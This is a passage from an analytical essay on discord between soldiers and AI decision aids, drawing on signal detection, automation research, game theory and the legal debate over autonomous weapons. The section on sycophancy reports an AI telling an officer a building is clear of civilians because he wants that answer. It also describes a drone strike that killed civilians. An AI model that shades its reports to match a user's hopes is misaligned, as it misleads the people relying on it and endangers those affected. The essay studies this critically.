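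That last result comes partly from the choice of bell curves. Some real errors, such as fuel figures in a flight plan that don't add up, are easy to separate completely from correct outputs. The trade-off follows logically whenever people can't fully tell right outputs from wrong ones, but whether they can has to be established empirically for each task.

An AI recommendation can also move the analyst's threshold. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), it affects how much evidence she considers sufficient, and therefore which errors she makes. Two displays could therefore lead to the same number of failures but a different mix of accepted errors and wrongful rejections, which a count of total failures would not show. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. The overseer's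 task is harder when she has to recognise both.

### Adaptation, lost practice and software updates

People often take more risks when they feel safer, which researchers call risk compensation. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) gives examples from road safety. The economist Sam Peltzman found that death rates from car accidents did not fall after new safety measures, and suggested that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully. Other researchers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front, and that adaptive cruise control encouraged drivers to look at their phones. Christianson and colleagues acknowledge that later work found a less clear relationship than Peltzman did.

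In a military team, compensation would probably weaken a safeguard without cancelling it. Suppose the corporal with the drones catches 90% of errors alone, and a new reviewer catches 80% of those she misses, so that 2% get through. If she relaxes because of the reviewer and catches only 60%, then 8% get through, which is four times as many as her commander expected but still fewer than the original 10%. The safeguard would let more errors through than before only if her own catch rate fell below 50%.

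Loss of practice is a more serious problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, often the hardest ones, to operators. Operators have to take over when the automation fails, but because it seldom fails, they get little practice. The rest of the time they watch for rare faults, the job Bode warned about. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training.

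Brittain-Hale and Soldaat make a similar argument about senior officers. Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. They argue that officers need practice to develop this ability and experience to sustain it, and that AI erodes both. An army could test this by switching off the software in an exercise and comparing officers who normally use it with officers who don't, though a difference might take years to appear.

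Researchers at Wharton, an American business school, found that people using large language models spent less and less time checking the results, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026). Users relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

Remedies for discord can conflict. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes having too much to verify from having too little to stay alert. The same person can face both problems in one day, and they call for almost opposite responses. A sergeant with forty labels to check at four in the morning needs fewer labels, but on a quiet afternoon she may need planted errors to keep her attention.

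These are all empirical claims about people's behaviour, which training can change. Christianson and colleagues cite road-safety research in which people who learned about risk compensation corrected themselves. An armed force can give its soldiers back the practice they lose, but only by taking them away from other work.

Software updates could undo a drone handler's training, and they also cause discord in ordinary automation, as in the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing moved the engines to save fuel, which changed how the aircraft flew. To avoid the cost of training pilots for a new type, it added software that made the plane handle like an older 737. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings caused this software to push two aircraft into repeated dives, killing everyone aboard. Christianson and colleagues blame Boeing's and the regulator's misplaced trust in the software. The crashes also show that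 a change meant to preserve pilots' expectations can produce behaviour their experience has not prepared them for.

Discord after an update is temporary if the software then stays the same. If a crew needs four weeks to relearn where the software makes mistakes and a new version arrives every two weeks, the crew never catches up. Christianson and colleagues recommend introducing AI gradually, starting in training.

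### Different goals and different information

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, published in the Australian Army Journal in 2026, argues that most AI is unsuitable for military teams because developers built it to decide as if it were alone. Such a system treats other people's deliberate actions as chance events. The article calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who wrongly believed he was alone on his island.

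The article uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how poor coordination can leave a group worse off. If two prisoners both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Each prisoner is better off testifying whatever the other does, so both testify and serve four years in total instead of two. The extra two years are the "price of anarchy". The article warns that an army could create a similar problem in its teams by combining machines from different suppliers, particularly where communications are poor.

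The sergeant and her software can have different goals, even though they are not rivals like the prisoners. The developers may have set the software to find as many military vehicles as possible, while she also cares about farmers and the planners' deadline. In the ResQu model, a person and a machine can use different thresholds for calling something a target. Suppose they have identical evidence with a sensitivity of 1.5, but the software wrongly calls 20% of civilian vehicles military and she wrongly calls only 5% military. They will disagree about 15% of the civilian vehicles and 30% of the military ones, even though they are equally able to tell the two kinds apart.

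Developers could remove this discord by giving the software her threshold. The discord would come back as soon as the commander's priorities changed, unless someone changed the software too.

Even if the corporal and her drones shared the same goals, they could still act at odds if they had different information. According to *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, the thinking in a combat unit is spread across people, tools and surroundings, not located in individual minds. Suppose the corporal and one of her drones share the goal of finding a convoy that is equally likely to be on the north or the south road. A patrol whose reports are right 80% of the time tells her it went north. The drone's image analysis, which is right 70% of the time, indicates south. If each acts on its own evidence, they go to different roads. If they pool their evidence, the odds are 12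 to 7 in favour of the north road, a probability of about 63%, and both should go there.

Communication therefore removes this kind of disagreement if there is a working radio and time to use it. Otherwise, each has to estimate what the other believes, and then what the other believes about those beliefs. In theory this sequence never ends, although the Army Journal article cites studies suggesting that later steps matter less and less.

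The article presents a framework but no trial, so it can't show how much discord would remain in a real team. It leaves trust, testing and ethics to future research. But it gives some reason for optimism, because a machine that took account of its own uncertainty would sometimes ask its commander a question or move to a better viewpoint.

The same mathematics applies to deception. An enemy gains when a soldier and her AI misunderstand each other, so he will jam their radio, hide launchers among farm trucks and put out decoys. Much of the research on automation comes from aviation and medicine, where teams rarely face someone looking for new ways to confuse them.

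### Which arguments weaken as AI improves

| Source of discord | Logical or empirical | Likely effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight needs disagreement | Logical, if the AI is ever wrong | Fewer useful disagreements |
| Imperfect discrimination | The trade-off is logical; its size is empirical | Fewer errors, though they may be harder to recognise |
| Risk compensation and lost practice | Empirical | Probably more of both |
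| Software updates | Empirical | Depends on how often and how predictably the software changes |
| Different goals | Empirical | Less, if the AI can learn what its user wants and follow changes |
| Different information | Empirical, though disagreement can follow even with perfect reasoning | Less where communications work |
| Enemy deception | Empirical | Uncertain, because the enemy's AI improves too |

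Whether enough discord will remain to justify expensive training and monitoring matters more than the nearly trivial claim that it can never reach zero. The answer will differ by task. Software that reads serial numbers off crates may soon cause too little discord to matter, but when software infers from a man's phone records whether he is a fighter, even the people who check it may not know the right answer.

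### More accurate AI and better explanations

Higher accuracy is the most obvious remedy and would remove a great deal of discord. Suppose engineers cut the error rate of the sergeant's software from 5% to 0.5%, so that 1,000 labels contain 5 errors instead of 50. If her sensitivity stays at 1.5 and she still rejects 1% of correct labels, she accepts 4 wrong labels, down from 40.

But she now rejects ten correct labels for every error she catches, so about one in eleven of her objections is right, compared with about half before the improvement. The planning officers would soon stop taking her objections seriously, and she might stop making them, which could be sensible. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also uses a signal detection model, and finds that accepting more of the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate.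 It is hard for the sergeant to know whether she or the AI is more accurate, since that may change with the weather.

Automation can make failures less common but far more serious, according to a War on the Rocks article by staff of Rebellion Defense, a military software company. As a supplier, the company has an interest in the kind of teaming it recommends. But the claim is plausible for software that runs in many headquarters at once, because one fault could reach all of them before anyone noticed.

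The experiments did not show that explanations help people catch errors. In signal detection terms, an explanation helps if it increases the sergeant's sensitivity, for example by revealing the age of an image. Otherwise, it may only change her threshold. Even a useful explanation takes time to read, so it adds to the burden of verification that Hallsworth describes.

### AI that agrees with its user

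The trials with medics suggested that users are more willing to delegate to an AI that has been given their priorities. But the AI may also adopt their mistakes. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to match its outputs to the user's views even when those views are wrong. In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) expects sycophancy in military AI to aggravate individual users' biases in the short term and lead whole organisations to trust AI too much in the long term.

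*Digital yes-men* (2025), a summary from the Asser Institute, the law institute in The Hague where Kwik works, gives an example of sycophancy. An AI tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians, as he hopes, when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. Sycophancy arises from training because language models learn from human writing, which tends to be agreeable, and the people who rate the models' answers prefer those that match their own beliefs.

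Sycophancy is the clearest case in which reducing discord makes a team less safe. Suppose an officer misjudges whether a building is empty in 10% of cases, and an AI is wrong equally often, but its errors are independent of the officer's. They disagree in 18% of cases, and both are wrong in only 1%. If the AI simply repeats what the officer believes, they never disagree, but both are wrong in 10% of cases, ten times as often as before.

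The officer would also feel more confident. Washington Technology reports on a Princeton paper that found a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

An AI can align with a user without being sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that sycophancy requires three conditions: the user gives a cue, the AI shifts its answer towards it, and the answer gets worse. The officer can ask for a shorter report and get one without any sycophancy. But if he writes "confirm that the building is clear" and the family disappears from the report, all three conditions hold. A tester could give the AI identical intelligence with requests from officers who expect different answers, then check that the facts in its reports stay the same.

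Passing such a test would not show how officers react to a flattering answer. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that current research on sycophancy does not measure how people perceive it, and that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviour.

Developers can reduce sycophancy by training a model on examples in which someone corrects a false assumption, and by penalising agreement with false statements. Kwik argues that design can never deal with it completely, so users need training too. An officer can learn to ask "Who is in the building?" instead of asking for confirmation that it is empty. Better models might largely prove Kwik's prediction wrong, but the training costs little and would also help when the officer questions a human subordinate.

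### Removing the human

If discord requires a soldier and a machine, an armed force could end it by removing the soldier. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, makes a serious case for sometimes doing so in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where the state that wants to use it can prove that it complies with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers do. He thinks such weapons may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban combat.

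Heller's main evidence is that bias, fear, anger and exhaustion distort soldiers' decisions, and he sees little sign that training can correct this. Training cannot expose soldiers to a realistic fear of death. Machines feel no fear and do not sleep, so armies can train them in many more situations. He also argues that much of the law depends on visible facts, such as whether a soldier has raised his hands, and seldom on judging what someone intends.

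On teams, he accepts that automation bias is real, but points out that it does harm only when the AI is wrong. When the AI is right, the person is likely to be the problem, because people also reject good advice. He therefore wants humans in the loop only when the weapon cannot be trusted. The sergeant with the improved software fits his argument. Alone, the software would make 5 mistakes in 1,000 labels. With her reviewing the labels, the total rises to 14, because she catches one of the wrong labels but rejects ten correct ones.

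Heller is replying to three legal and political scholars. Marta Bo objects that nobody has good statistics on human errors in targeting, so the comparison has no benchmark. She also argues that states mostly plan to team people with AI, not replace them. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic argue that developers build these systems on limited and sometimes synthetic data, which will make them brittle in war. They also think it matters that a machine has no conception of the value of a life.

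Some of this disagreement, such as whether a machine can recognise surrender, is empirical, and Heller is right that evidence could settle it. Hehir says a machine cannot, Bo notes that many states still find this difficult, and Heller thinks it depends on recognising visible signs. A trial could measure how often machines and soldiers each recognise surrender correctly in smoke, at night and when wounded people cannot raise their hands.

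The Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025) summarises a chapter in which Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock argue that comparing people with machines overlooks how AI changes targeting as a whole. By the officers' account, Lavender's main effect in Gaza was to make a much longer list of targets practical. A machine that made half as many errors per target as a person could still kill more civilians if it led an army to attack ten times as many targets. Heller's test would need to count total harm as well as errors per decision.

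The moral objection does not depend on how good the AI is. Heller asks why anyone should accept more civilian deaths so that a human can make the decision, and complains that his critics' faith in humanity cannot be proved wrong. A moral principle doesn't have to be a testable prediction, but those who hold this one should say how many extra deaths it would justify and what kind of human involvement would satisfy it. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, ask whether operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices". An officer who checks only the target's sex exercises little of the moral judgement that Schwarz and Renic want to protect.

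In some places the enemy is already forcing the choice. Monocle's *Balancing ethics and efficiency* explains that jamming makes remotely controlled systems ineffective, so Ukrainian forces have a strong reason to want more autonomy. Russia has the same reason. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by Russian drones that their operators could no longer control. Developers had trained the drones to find fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them. Moffett calls it the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians, and thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime.

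Removing the operator did not remove the discord. Assuming that whoever launched the drone meant it to hit the canisters, it did not fly where he intended, and he could not correct it. People also chose the type of target, the place and the time. They had to predict what the drone would do there, and they could be wrong in the same ways as a soldier watching a screen. A single attack can't show whether autonomous drones kill more civilians than piloted ones, and pilots miss too.

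The published DASH results do not include a full comparison of soldiers alone, the machine alone and the two together. Such a comparison would test Heller's condition and provide the human error rates that Bo finds missing.
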